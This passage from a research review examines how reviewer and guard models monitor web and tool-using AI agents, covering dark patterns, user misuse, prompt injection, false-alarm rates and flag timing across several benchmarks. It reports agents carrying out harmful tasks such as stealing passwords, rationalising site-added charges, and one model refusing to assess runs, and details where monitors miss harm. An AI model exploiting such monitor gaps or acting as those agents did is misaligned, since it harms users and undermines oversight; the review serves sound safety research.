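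Yang and colleagues took a stricter approach. They tied every permission to words in the original instruction, so nothing the agent reads on a website can extend it. If a vague request leaves a consequence uncertain, their defence looks for more evidence and withholds the action if the uncertainty remains. However, a very literal reviewer could also object to a compulsory delivery charge, which the user didn't mention and can't avoid.

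Two of Cuvin and colleagues' traces show agents filling such gaps in the site's favour, even though the agents' prompts defined dark patterns and gave examples. One agent, buying a 3D printer for $459.40, found that the site had preselected express shipping for almost ten dollars more. It considered this expensive but reasoned, "I'll probably want it quickly", although the user had apparently given no deadline. Another agent found an item called "Packaging" in the cart with a gaming headset stand. The total of $928.20 was higher than it expected, but it attributed this to quality materials and headed for the checkout.

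These are again agents' thoughts, and no study described here varied how specific the request was. Researchers could test the explanation fairly easily by running the same tasks with and without the words "no extras" and comparing how often the reviewer missed the addition.

Even a more precise rule about extras would not cover the headphones. The user asked for wireless headphones, and model B fits that request even if the agent prefers it to A only because of a misleading tag. Yang and colleagues' definition works well when a site adds something to an order, but it is much less useful when a site influences a choice that the user left to the agent, because the reviewer would also have to know how the user wanted the agent to choose.

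### Persuasion and deception

A reviewer is sometimes right to approve a sales page. Shops are allowed to advertise, recommend extras and announce real discounts, and a reviewer that treated all of this as manipulation would interrupt a lot of legitimate shopping.

Cuvin and colleagues exclude ordinary advertising from their definition of a dark pattern, but the warnings they gave agents were broader. In the warning about social proof, they included messages about other customers' activity whether the information was "real or fabricated", and told the agent to pick any other item. An agent that followed this advice would reject a shop's most popular kettle because the shop had truthfully described it as popular, which would leave the user worse off if it was also the best kettle.

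A reviewer often can't tell persuasion from deception by looking at the page. A true claim that 37 people are viewing a kettle looks the same as a false one. To find out whether a countdown is real, the reviewer would have to come back after it ended. The reviewer also can't observe the designer's intention. A more capable model could use better clues, such as a "sale" price that matches the normal price elsewhere, but in some cases the evidence would fit both an honest shop and a dishonest one. The reviewer would then have to treat both the same way, either interrupting the honest shop or letting the dishonest one pass.

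DECEPTICON's control pages cannot measure this trade-off well, because the control for a page with a false countdown has no countdown. A detector could classify both pages correctly by flagging every countdown. A fairer test would add a version with a real countdown.

The objection is weaker against a reviewer that checks the order instead of the sales technique. The user may want to know about an $8 warranty even if the shop added it lawfully and displayed the price clearly. The reviewer could ask the user about it in one short question, without accusing the shop of anything. Checking the order wouldn't work for urgency or social proof, which can change which product the agent buys without adding a line to the order.

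### How strong the evidence is for each explanation

Ranked by the evidence that they lead reviewers to pass deceptive flows, from strongest to weakest, the explanations are as follows:

1. **Web state.** The donation and price scenarios provide 90 tasks in which the agent's ordinary progress towards a purchase could produce the wrong outcome, and two reviewers of actions made almost no difference. The main gap is that the reviewers' own verdicts are missing.
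2. **Missing categories.** Llama Guard 4's published list has an obvious gap, and the results on prompt injection suggest that such gaps matter. Nobody has measured the effect on dark patterns, and it applies only to general guard models.
3. **Sales language.** The traces are vivid, but they come from agents, and warnings worked best against some of the most familiar sales techniques.
4. **Separate labels for each action.** The argument from WebGuard's definitions is sound as far as it goes. It has no direct test behind it, and SafePred's failure with donations suggests that looking further ahead would not be enough.
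5. **Vague requests.** The support consists of a few agents' guesses about what their users wanted. This could still turn out to be one of the more important explanations, because even a reviewer with a complete view of the cart has to decide which items the user would have refused.

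## Detecting misuse by the agent's own user

A reviewer that checks only whether an action matches the request will approve misuse, because the agent is doing what the user asked. If the user has asked for regulated chemicals, even the full order summary would only confirm that the order matches the request.

To detect misuse, a reviewer needs a standard from outside the user's request, such as a written policy or its own estimate of the harm. It also can't settle a doubtful case by asking the user. Asking for confirmation before payment is useful if a shop has added a warranty the user didn't request, but a user who set out to buy dangerous chemicals would approve the order. The reviewer therefore has to block the action or refer it to someone else, such as the developer's staff.

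Even a good policy leaves some cases hard to judge. A company's security team may send colleagues a fake phishing email to see who clicks on it, and an agent would take much the same steps for the team as for a thief. The reviewer usually cannot confirm who the user is or what permission they have.

In the studies below, agents typed commands, operated a desktop or called software tools, and only some of their work involved web pages. The studies' detection rates are therefore indirect evidence about reviewers of web agents.

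### Harmful tasks on a computer

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 104 tasks in which the user openly asked for something harmful. Half are computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, stealing passwords or changing a company's revenue figures. The other half are harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing fake news.

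The agents worked on an isolated Linux computer. They typed commands into a terminal, had the administrator's password and could take up to 15 steps. Software then checked the state of the computer, for example whether the firewall was off, so failed attempts did not count as successes.

All nine models tested completed a large share of the computer tasks, from 42% for GPT-5 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They all completed fewer when working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, as many web agents do, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed 88.5%.

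Models also complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 4% of the chatbot-style requests in an ordinary chat and 21% when it had a terminal, and seven of the other eight models also completed more of them with a terminal. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the results show why a developer might not want to rely on the agent's own refusals.

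The researchers then used four models as reviewers. At each step, the reviewer judged whether the task was malicious, and a single flag counted as a detection. In the main test, the reviewer received the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and the agent's actions. The table gives recall, averaged over the nine agents.

| Reviewer | Chatbot-style requests | Computer tasks | Computer tasks, actions only |
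|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 78% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 69% |

For most pairs of reviewer and agent, recall on computer tasks was between 65% and 85%. This is low given that the reviewer could read the instruction and some instructions stated the harmful purpose outright. Tian and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's single reply is easier to interpret than a series of individually ambiguous actions.

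They don't report a false alarm rate. They did write harmless versions of the computer tasks, but they used these to test an agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and not the reviewers. (It refused none of the harmless versions and completed 83% of them, compared with 60% of the harmful ones, so many of its failures on the harmful tasks were refusals.)

Average recall fell from 77% to 65% when the classifiers couldn't see the agent's reasoning (last column of the table). The missing reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because this test also withheld the user's instruction and left out every task that the agent had refused at once. For GPT-5, only 23 of the 52 tasks remained. If a refusal makes a harmful task easy to recognise, leaving out the refused tasks would lower recall by itself.

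Three of the agents, the two Gemini models and Mistral Large 2, each refused at most one computer task, so the two tests cover almost the same tasks for them. Their average fell only from 74% to 72%. The reasoning and the instruction together may therefore have helped the reviewers much less than the overall comparison suggests.

A more promising approach had the reviewer summarise each interaction first and then combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection by up to 13% and helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

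### Why a single action reveals little about intent

In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, an agent copied pictures from one folder to another. The same commands could have been used for a backup, and a reviewer given only the commands approved them. A reviewer also given the agent's reasoning flagged the task, because the reasoning repeated the user's wish to move the files "stealthily".

Extra context can also mislead a reviewer. Another agent's user wanted to overheat a computer, so the agent put the processor under heavy load and then shut the machine down. The reviewer that received only the commands flagged them as harmful, but the one with the extra context classified them as a legitimate stress test.

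Clicks usually reveal even less than commands do, since a click on "Add to cart" is the same for every buyer. Bayes' rule shows why such a click is poor evidence. If $a$ is the action, then

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid a)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid\text{harmful})}{P(a\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before the reviewer considers the action, that the user's purpose is harmful. The fraction before it compares how likely the action is under a harmful purpose with how likely it is under a harmless one. Nearly everyone who buys something online clicks "Add to cart", so for that click this fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 intends harm. A reviewer given only the click should still put the chance at about one in 10,000.

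The product itself may change the odds a great deal, and so may a combination of searches, purchases and messages that few harmless users would make. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, $h$ is a harmful goal, $m_t$ is the latest message and $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything before it. In the hardest cases,

$$P(h\mid m_t)\approx 0 \quad\text{but}\quad P(h\mid \tau_{t-1},m_t)\rightarrow 1$$

The user's goal is nearly certain from the full trajectory but almost impossible to tell from the latest message alone. Reviewers that receive the trajectory can therefore detect misuse more easily, though the evidence may become clear only after the agent has done some of the harm.

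### Testing misuse and prompt injection together

Researchers have usually studied misuse and prompt injection separately. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues combined them in a benchmark of about 6,200 records. They argue that the reviewer's job in both cases is to recognise when the agent starts to do something harmful, whoever asked for it.

In the misuse records, the user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests. In the injection records, the harmful instruction arrives in the result of a tool call, such as an email the agent reads. The agents call tools rather than click through websites. A Gemma 4 model wrote the misuse records, including simulated results from web search, email and payment tools. It also continued injection records that began as runs by other models, so no agent carried out a harmful action on a real system.

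The researchers compared three main designs for a reviewer:

- One receives only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- One receives the whole conversation and rates the intent behind the tasks so far.
- One receives the whole conversation but rates only the agent's latest action.

Each reviewer gives a score from 1 to 10. The table shows recall at the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 10% of the harmless records. It also includes the general guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The misuse column leaves out a harder set in which harmless requests come between the harmful ones.

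| Reviewer | Misuse by the user | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4, latest message alone | 80.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 4, intent of the conversation | 97.5% | No usable threshold |
| Gemma 4, latest action in context | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, latest action in context | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, latest action in context | 54.9% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 83.4% | 49.1% |
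| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's policy | 89.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.3% | 24.2% |

The Gemma reviewer that judged intent did best on misuse but was useless against injections, where its false alarm rate never fell below 63%. Every injection record contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless records, in which the agent ignores it. A reviewer that judges the conversation's content reacts to the instruction in both cases. Judging the agent's latest action instead solved this problem but lowered recall on misuse by about two points.

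Claude Haiku's low recall on misuse is partly due to its coarse scores. At the strictest threshold it flagged no harmless records, and at the next threshold it flagged more than 10% of them. The researchers also tested it on only a quarter of the records.

A policy list written for the benchmark raised Llama Guard 4's recall by six points on misuse but only three on injections. Even without the list, the classifier did fairly well on misuse, probably because goals such as stealing passwords are closer to the crimes in its standard categories than goals such as making an unwanted purchase.

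A false alarm rate of 10% is very high for detecting misuse. Misuse is probably rare, so nearly all flags would fall on innocent users. They couldn't clear a flag just by confirming what they wanted, as they could with a warning about a warranty. Pramod and colleagues considered a limit of 2%, but five of the six combinations of Gemma design and threat had no usable threshold at that limit.

### Early flags and refusals

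Pramod and colleagues also measured when each reviewer raised its first flag. They counted a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the user's goal. In one record, the agent drafts a phishing email, sends it to a company's staff, and then sends stolen financial data to the user's chosen address. Under this rule, a flag on the draft would be too early, and a flag raised after the agent sent the data would be too late.

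The Gemma reviewer that judged the latest action in context flagged 96% of the harmful misuse records, using a threshold set in advance on separate harmless records. Its first flag was timely in only 21% of all the harmful records, too early in 74%, and too late in less than 1%. A stricter threshold, chosen after the results were known, raised the timely share to 43%.

The reviewer is probably better than these scores suggest. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three reviewers and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and only one involved no harmful content. A developer trying to prevent misuse might well prefer to stop the agent at the draft, but this would also block people with a lawful reason for the same preparation, such as the security team testing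 its colleagues.

The researchers also copied the harmful records and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, the reviewers that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, always before the refusal. The reviewers that judged intent usually gave the refusal a score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because it named the user's harmful purpose.

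Pramod and colleagues treat all of these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense if the reviewer's only task is to stop bad actions, but a flag on a refused request may be correct if the developer also wants to know which users are attempting harm.

All of these rates may be higher than a reviewer would achieve with a web agent. In the misuse records, the agent normally explains what it is about to do before it calls a tool. A call to send an email contains the recipient and the text, whereas a web agent's click on "Send" contains neither. The records also come from a simulation, and the benchmark doesn't test users who adapt to the reviewer.

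### General guard models on realistic agent runs

General guard models did far worse on runs with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, edits files and opens web pages on a user's computer. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) created 1,512 risky test cases for it and 742 harmless conversations. They ran the agent with real tools in isolated environments.

In 49% of the risky cases, the harmful content is in a single user message, and in 31% it is in a single file, web page or other tool result. In the remaining 21%, it is spread over several turns, which may involve either source. Some cases involve no malicious person. An agent might, for example, treat a vague request to clean up a folder as permission to delete important files. The published results for guard models don't separate these sources, so they don't include recall for user misuse alone.

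Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on runs by two agents. Each guard model labelled every turn safe or unsafe, and a run counted as detected if the model flagged any turn that contained harmful content. Depending on the agent and the type of test, Qwen3Guard caught between 3.3% and 17.8% of harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 caught between 2.7% and 5.6%.

Qwen3Guard's lowest result was close to random flagging. With an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B, it flagged 3.3% of harmful runs in one set of tests and 2.7% of harmless conversations. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught more of the harmful runs but also flagged more harmless conversations (5.2%). Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.8% of harmless conversations with either agent.

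These rates are hard to reconcile with Qwen3Guard's 69.3% on Pramod and colleagues' misuse records. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Pramod and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe" and allowed up to 10% false alarms, while Ma and colleagues used the model's ordinary verdicts. The harms also differ, since many of Ma and colleagues' cases involve changing a configuration file, installing an add-on or running a command. These actions can look like routine computer work, and they don't fit a list of harmful conversation topics.

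The guard models seem to have missed harms that a capable model could identify from the record of a run. To score the tests, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the complete record of each run and detailed criteria for the harm that the case was meant to produce. They compared its verdicts with a person's on 200 runs. Claude recognised 96% of the runs that the person had labelled harmful, and 91% of its harmful verdicts matched the person's. A live reviewer couldn't be expected to do as well, because it wouldn't know which harm to look for or how the run would end.

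### Guard models trained on what agents do

One way to improve a guard model is to train it on agents' trajectories instead of conversations. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces such guard models for agents that call tools. The guard models have to label a whole trajectory unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, even if its final reply is harmless.

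AgentDoG also classifies each risk by its source, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. The source categories separate malicious instructions given by the user from instructions hidden in a web page, document or screenshot. This could be useful for a web agent, because asking the user is a sensible response to a hidden instruction but not to misuse by the user. One failure type includes interaction with deceptive interface elements. The classification therefore covers web tasks in principle, although AgentDoG focuses on tool calls.

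Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, went further by generating training data from newly published threats. Their system works as follows:

1. It searches research papers and security reports for risks to agents. The first collection of 110 papers produced 28 categories of risk and 32 methods of attack.
2. It turns these into tasks that an agent can carry out. The full set has 7,308 tasks.
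3. OpenClaw attempts the tasks, and the system records its messages, tool calls, file changes and results.
4. The system labels each complete run safe or unsafe, and the researchers train existing guard models on the labelled runs.
5. The trained model's mistakes on a separate set of runs guide the search for new threats and the creation of more tasks.

The threats include both harmful goals in the user's requests and instructions hidden in files or other outside content. As with ASEval, the results combine the two types of threat.

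The main test used AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the model inside OpenClaw, existing guard models averaged 38.79% accuracy, and three models trained with BraveGuard averaged 82.38%. The lower average includes two versions of AgentDoG, which scored about 65%. The table gives results for some of the reviewers on these runs, with false alarm rates estimated from the published accuracy and recall.

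| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate (approx.) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.0% | 1% | 26.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.6% | 6% | 27.0% |
| AgentDoG, Llama version | 59.0% | 21% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 85.1% | 57% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B trained with BraveGuard | 91.3% | 38% | 83.7% |
| Llama Guard trained with BraveGuard | 92.8% | 47% | 82.5% |

Training changed Qwen3Guard from a model that flagged almost nothing into one that caught nine in ten unsafe runs. It also beat GPT-5.4 on both recall and false alarms. (The researchers had wanted to use GPT-5.5 as a reviewer, but it often refused to assess the runs.)

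But the accuracy figures exaggerate the improvement. About 74% of these runs were unsafe, so a reviewer that flagged every run would have been about 74% accurate. The trained models beat that by about eight percentage points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro inside OpenClaw, about 93% of the runs were unsafe, and flagging every run would have been more accurate than any reviewer in the study.

A false alarm rate of 38% or more would be too high for everyday use, but the rate on ordinary tasks might be lower. AgentHazard's tasks are designed to produce harm, so its safe runs are presumably ones in which the agent refused, failed or stopped in time. These could be much harder for a reviewer to recognize as safe than a run in which the agent makes an ordinary purchase. Feng and colleagues don't report a separate test on ordinary tasks.

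In a test of how much each part of the method contributed, recall was about 61% after training on threats from a fixed list, 80% after adding newly published threats, and 91% after adding tasks based on the model's mistakes. These increases are only a rough guide, because the accuracy, recall and F1 scores for the first two versions are inconsistent with each other. The trained models were worse at detecting data theft and attempts to get round rules than destructive actions, perhaps because a destructive command is easier to recognise by itself.

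A second test suggests that trained guard models depend on the format of the records. On ATBench, a benchmark released with AgentDoG, the Llama version of AgentDoG had a recall of 98.4%, compared with 59.0% on the OpenClaw runs. BraveGuard's version of Qwen3Guard had a recall of 95.2% on ATBench, even though the records were in an unfamiliar format, compared with 10.8% for ordinary Qwen3Guard.

Feng and colleagues think AgentDoG did better on ATBench because the benchmark's format resembles AgentDoG's training data. A web agent's record, with its screenshots and clicks on numbered elements, would differ from both formats. Before using either model to detect misuse on websites, a developer would therefore need to test it on such records, and would probably have to train it on them too.

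## How errors on single actions add up over a task

A reviewer that checks every action has several chances during a task to notice a problem and many chances to interrupt the agent for no reason. The share of tasks it protects can therefore differ greatly from its detection rate per step, and even a low false alarm rate per step can mean frequent interruptions.

### Two formulas

Suppose a shop has added an unwanted warranty to the cart, and the reviewer has $k$ chances to notice it, with recall $r$ each time. If the chances are independent, so that missing the warranty once doesn't make a second miss more likely, the reviewer misses it every time with probability $(1-r)^k$. Therefore

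$$P(\text{at least one detection}) = 1-(1-r)^k$$

With a recall of 50%, three chances give 87.5%.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless steps, then over a harmless task of $n$ steps

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps ($f = 0.02$) and a task takes 15 steps, DECEPTICON's limit ($n = 15$), the reviewer would interrupt $1-0.98^{15}$, or about 26%, of harmless tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it could flag no more than about one harmless step in 290. Real monitors can reach the 26% rate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precisely stated rules. They caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

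Repeated reviews give a classifier another chance to catch a problem only if the problem is still visible in later reviews. If a task contains $m$ separate harmful actions, the classifier has to catch each one. If its recall on each action is $r$ and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches them all is $r^m$, or about 60% for ten harmful actions at 95% recall.

The number of useful chances to catch an error is also smaller than the number of steps, because a flag has to come before the agent does something it can't undo. Suppose the warranty enters the cart at step 6, the agent places the order at step 9, and the task continues to step 15. A reviewer that checks each proposed action can prevent the purchase at steps 7, 8 and 9, which at 50% recall gives the 87.5% above. Counting the six later checks would raise the figure to 99.8%, but they come too late to stop the payment.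 False alarms can still interrupt the agent at any step. If the order's contents appear only on the final page, the reviewer has one chance, and the probability of catching the error stays at 50%.

### Why repeated checks may help less than the formula suggests

DECEPTICON's detector study offers a rough test of independence, because it gives a detection rate per step and another per task. If $T$ is the share of tasks in which a model detected the dark pattern at least once, the first formula can be solved for the number of independent chances:

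$$k = \frac{\ln(1-T)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

The last column of the table is a calculation from the published rates, not a result that Cuvin and colleagues report.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | Tasks detected | Independent chances that would fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 73% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 63% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 66% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 69% | 0.9 |

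GPT-4o's detection rates per step and per task would fit about 3.4 independent chances to detect the pattern in each task, which is plausible if the pattern stays on the screen for a few steps. With 3.4 independent chances, GPT-5 would have detected the pattern in more than 98% of tasks. It did so in only 69%, which is lower than its rate per step. Independent chances can't explain this, because extra chances can only raise the share of tasks in which the pattern is detected.

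The task rate can be lower than the step rate because the step rate counts every step equally, which gives long tasks more weight, while the task rate counts each task once. The tasks GPT-5 detected were therefore probably longer than the ones it missed. Even if they were twice as long on average, GPT-5 would have had to be right at about 87% of their steps, and by definition it was right at none of the steps in the tasks it missed. Its errors appear to cluster by task, since it recognised some patterns almost every time and others never.

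This calculation assumes that the step rate covers only steps where a dark pattern is present. If the rate also counts steps where a model correctly reports that the page has none, it could exceed the task rate without any clustering.

More evidence comes from *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested guard models on agents that call software tools, not on web pages. One model, AgentDoG, correctly labelled only 26.5% of the safe examples. If each verdict were an independent draw, two attempts at the same example would disagree about 39% of the time ($2 \times 0.265 \times 0.735$). The reported "flip rate", apparently the share of verdicts that changed between attempts, was 6.3%. Three other models showed a similar gap, so a model that reviews the same input twice mostly repeats its first answer. Verdicts may vary more on web tasks because pages change from step to step, but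 a model that ignores a donation in the cart on one page may well ignore it on the next.

False alarms can cluster too. At a rate of 2% per step over 15 steps, between 2% and 30% of harmless tasks could be interrupted. The share is lowest if all the false alarms fall in a few tasks, and highest if no task has more than one. The 26% from the formula is near the top of this range. Clustering would spare most users but interrupt a few repeatedly. This could easily happen with tasks that need a sensitive tool. Zheng and colleagues examined 307 of their guard model's false alarms and found that 134 concerned harmless uses of such tools.

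### What a flag is worth to the user

Suppose one task in 100 is deceptive. The reviewer detects 70% of deceptive tasks and raises a false alarm in 5% of honest ones. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive tasks | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest tasks | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 70 of the 565 flags, or about 12%, are correct. If the agent asks the user to approve or reject each flagged action, the user will get five or six requests per hundred tasks, and on average fewer than one will concern a real deception. Since the user would be right to approve about seven requests in eight, they could easily start approving all of them without reading them.

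Programmers seem to do something like this. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But if users of the shopping agent approved 97% of flagged actions whether or not the flags were correct, the 70 correct flags would stop about two deceptive purchases.

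For half of the flags to be correct, the reviewer could raise a false alarm in only 0.7% of honest tasks. If false alarms on different steps are independent, that is about one false alarm every 2,100 steps.

These results depend heavily on how common deception is, and 1% may be too low for dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues cite surveys that found dark patterns on most of the websites and apps they examined. If one task in ten were deceptive, 61% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. But many of those flags might concern a false countdown or a "most popular" label that made no difference to the purchase, so users could tire of correct warnings too.

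Raising the threshold for a flag doesn't always help. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms that monitors raised on records of agents' runs from two safety benchmarks. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs, depending on the dataset and monitor. The monitors often gave true and false alarms similar scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. Unsafe behaviour is probably far more common in these benchmarks than in everyday shopping.

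The researchers trained a separate model to rank the alarms so that people could review the likely false ones first. The model needed a small set of runs known to be safe, but no labels for the alarms themselves. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method the researchers tested. This might help a company's staff work through a queue, but it doesn't prevent the original alarms, so it wouldn't help a user who is waiting for an order to go through.

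### Whether the flag comes in time

Most benchmarks give a reviewer full credit for a detection at any point in the run. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) instead measures when the first flag comes. Its runs involve programming agents, not web agents, and cover harms such as stealing data, deleting databases and gaining unauthorised access. Language models wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns, and each harmful run is labelled with the step where the agent first goes wrong.

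Let $s_r$ be that step and $s_d$ the step of the reviewer's first flag. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the flag came at the first harmful step or up to three steps later:

$$\text{EIR}_3 = \frac{\text{runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r+3}{\text{all detected harmful runs}}$$

Multiplying this by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the reviewer flagged in time. A flag before $s_r$ earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

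The main test had 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones. The reviewer saw one step at a time and judged each action before the agent carried it out.

| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs flagged in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 97% | 85% |
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
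| The rules, with GPT-4.1-mini for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The text-matching rules had almost as high a recall as o4-mini, but their first flag came an average of five steps before the first harmful action, usually because harmless code matched a rule. Stopping the run at that flag might still prevent harm, but the rules would also stop more than three-quarters of harmless runs.

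Felicia and colleagues also calculated that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be correct, compared with 8.9% of the rules' alerts. If 1% were harmful, about 15% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be correct, and about 50% of o4-mini's. However, o4-mini's false alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 108 runs, so the true rate could be several times higher.

The results were much worse on a larger set with 639 harmful runs. GPT-4.1-mini's recall was 62%, its false alarm rate was 36.4% and its early intervention rate was 59%. The researchers used the smaller set for their main results because its runs came from incident patterns that were not used to develop the detectors. They argue that the larger set's harmless runs were unusually hard for a language model to recognise as safe. That could explain the extra false alarms but not the lower recall.

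Longer runs were also harder. On the larger set, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate fell from 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for runs of 15 to 20. Giving the model the previous five steps as well as the current one raised the rate from 52% to 59%, but with the whole run it was 55%.

A window of three steps makes sense for a data theft that takes many commands, since a late flag can still save some of the data. It is too long for a purchase, where a flag one step after "Place order" is already too late. GPT-4.1-mini detected 62% of the harmful runs in the larger set, but it flagged only 34% of those within one step of the first harmful action, or about 21% of all harmful runs.

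### How step-level errors affect finished tasks

Two other projects tested reviewers on single tool calls, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, before the agent carried them out. Neither used web pages. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, TS-Guard, that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It caught 97.0%, 93.9% and 89.5% of unsafe calls on three sets of records. The lowest figure comes from AgentDojo, where instructions hidden in emails and other content are meant to make the agent misuse ordinary tools.

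TS-Guard and the general models it was compared with could also label a call "controversial". The table shows the AgentDojo results with and without that label counted as a flag. The false alarm rates are estimates based on the published accuracy, recall and number of calls.

| Reviewer | Recall, controversial flagged | False alarms (approx.) | Recall, controversial allowed | False alarms (approx.) |
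|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% | 99.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 25% | 84.9% | 14% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7% | 52.8% | 1% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged most of the safe ones. By the formula, it would raise at least one false alarm in 98% of tasks with four safe calls, compared with about 26% for TS-Guard under the same rule. Allowing controversial calls would reduce TS-Guard's figure to about 3%, but TS-Guard would then miss nearly half of the unsafe calls. Many unsafe calls do harm immediately, so reviewing later calls couldn't prevent it. Ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the safe calls in this test come from runs that often contained an injection. Mou and colleagues found that injections made several models more likely to flag harmless calls.

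Zheng and colleagues developed StepGuard, a small guard model that can judge either a proposed tool call or a completed trajectory. It judged 84.8% of single calls and 83.0% of trajectories correctly. Its training examples include pairs of runs with the same history, where the agent makes a harmful call in one run and a safe choice in the other. This should teach the model to judge the action itself, not just the suspicious material around it.

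After initial training, the model correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving more weight to whichever group it was classifying less accurately. This raised accuracy on safe examples to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%.

StepGuard then checked every tool call by a live agent. The middle column shows the share of injection attacks that succeeded. For AgentHarm, it instead shows a score for how far the agent carried out its user's harmful requests.

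| Benchmark | Harm, without → with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The reviewer did not reduce the number of harmless tasks the agent finished on AgentDojo, where it made about four checks per task. It did reduce that number on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, including shopping, and whose outside content sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. On AgentHarm, the agent did not finish about a quarter of the harmless tasks it would have finished without the reviewer.

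Small differences in step-level accuracy can have a larger effect on how many tasks an agent completes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the extra weighting improved accuracy on safe examples by 3.1 percentage points. In live use, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 points on AgentDyn, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose by 0.3 points on each.

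How much harm false alarms do also depends on what happens after an action is flagged. StepGuard blocks the call and lets the agent revise it, so a false alarm doesn't have to end the task. When Mou and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an agent under attack on AgentDojo, it completed 42.8% of users' tasks if it received TS-Guard's flags as feedback, but 20.8% if each flag ended the run.

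## What happens after the reviewer raises a flag

A flag does not protect the user until something acts on it. Suppose a reviewer notices the $8 warranty just as the agent is about to click "Place order" for the $35 kettle. The reviewer, or the software around it, can then do one of four things:

- Warn the agent, which decides for itself what to do next.
- Block the click.
- Ask the user whether they want the warranty.
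- Repair the web state by taking the warranty out of the cart, then let the agent carry on.

The agent may ignore a warning, and blocking the order may leave the user without a kettle. The user may approve the order without reading the confirmation question. Repairing the order could remove something the user wanted, and it works only if the shop offers a way to remove items.

### What a correct warning is worth

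Cuvin and colleagues tested two kinds of warning on DECEPTICON's 600 generated tasks. The general warning, a passage in the agent's prompt, defined the main kinds of dark pattern, gave examples and told the agent to avoid them. The specific warning, which they call the guardrail defence, told the agent which category of dark pattern was on the site and how to respond. The table shows how often the dark patterns succeeded.

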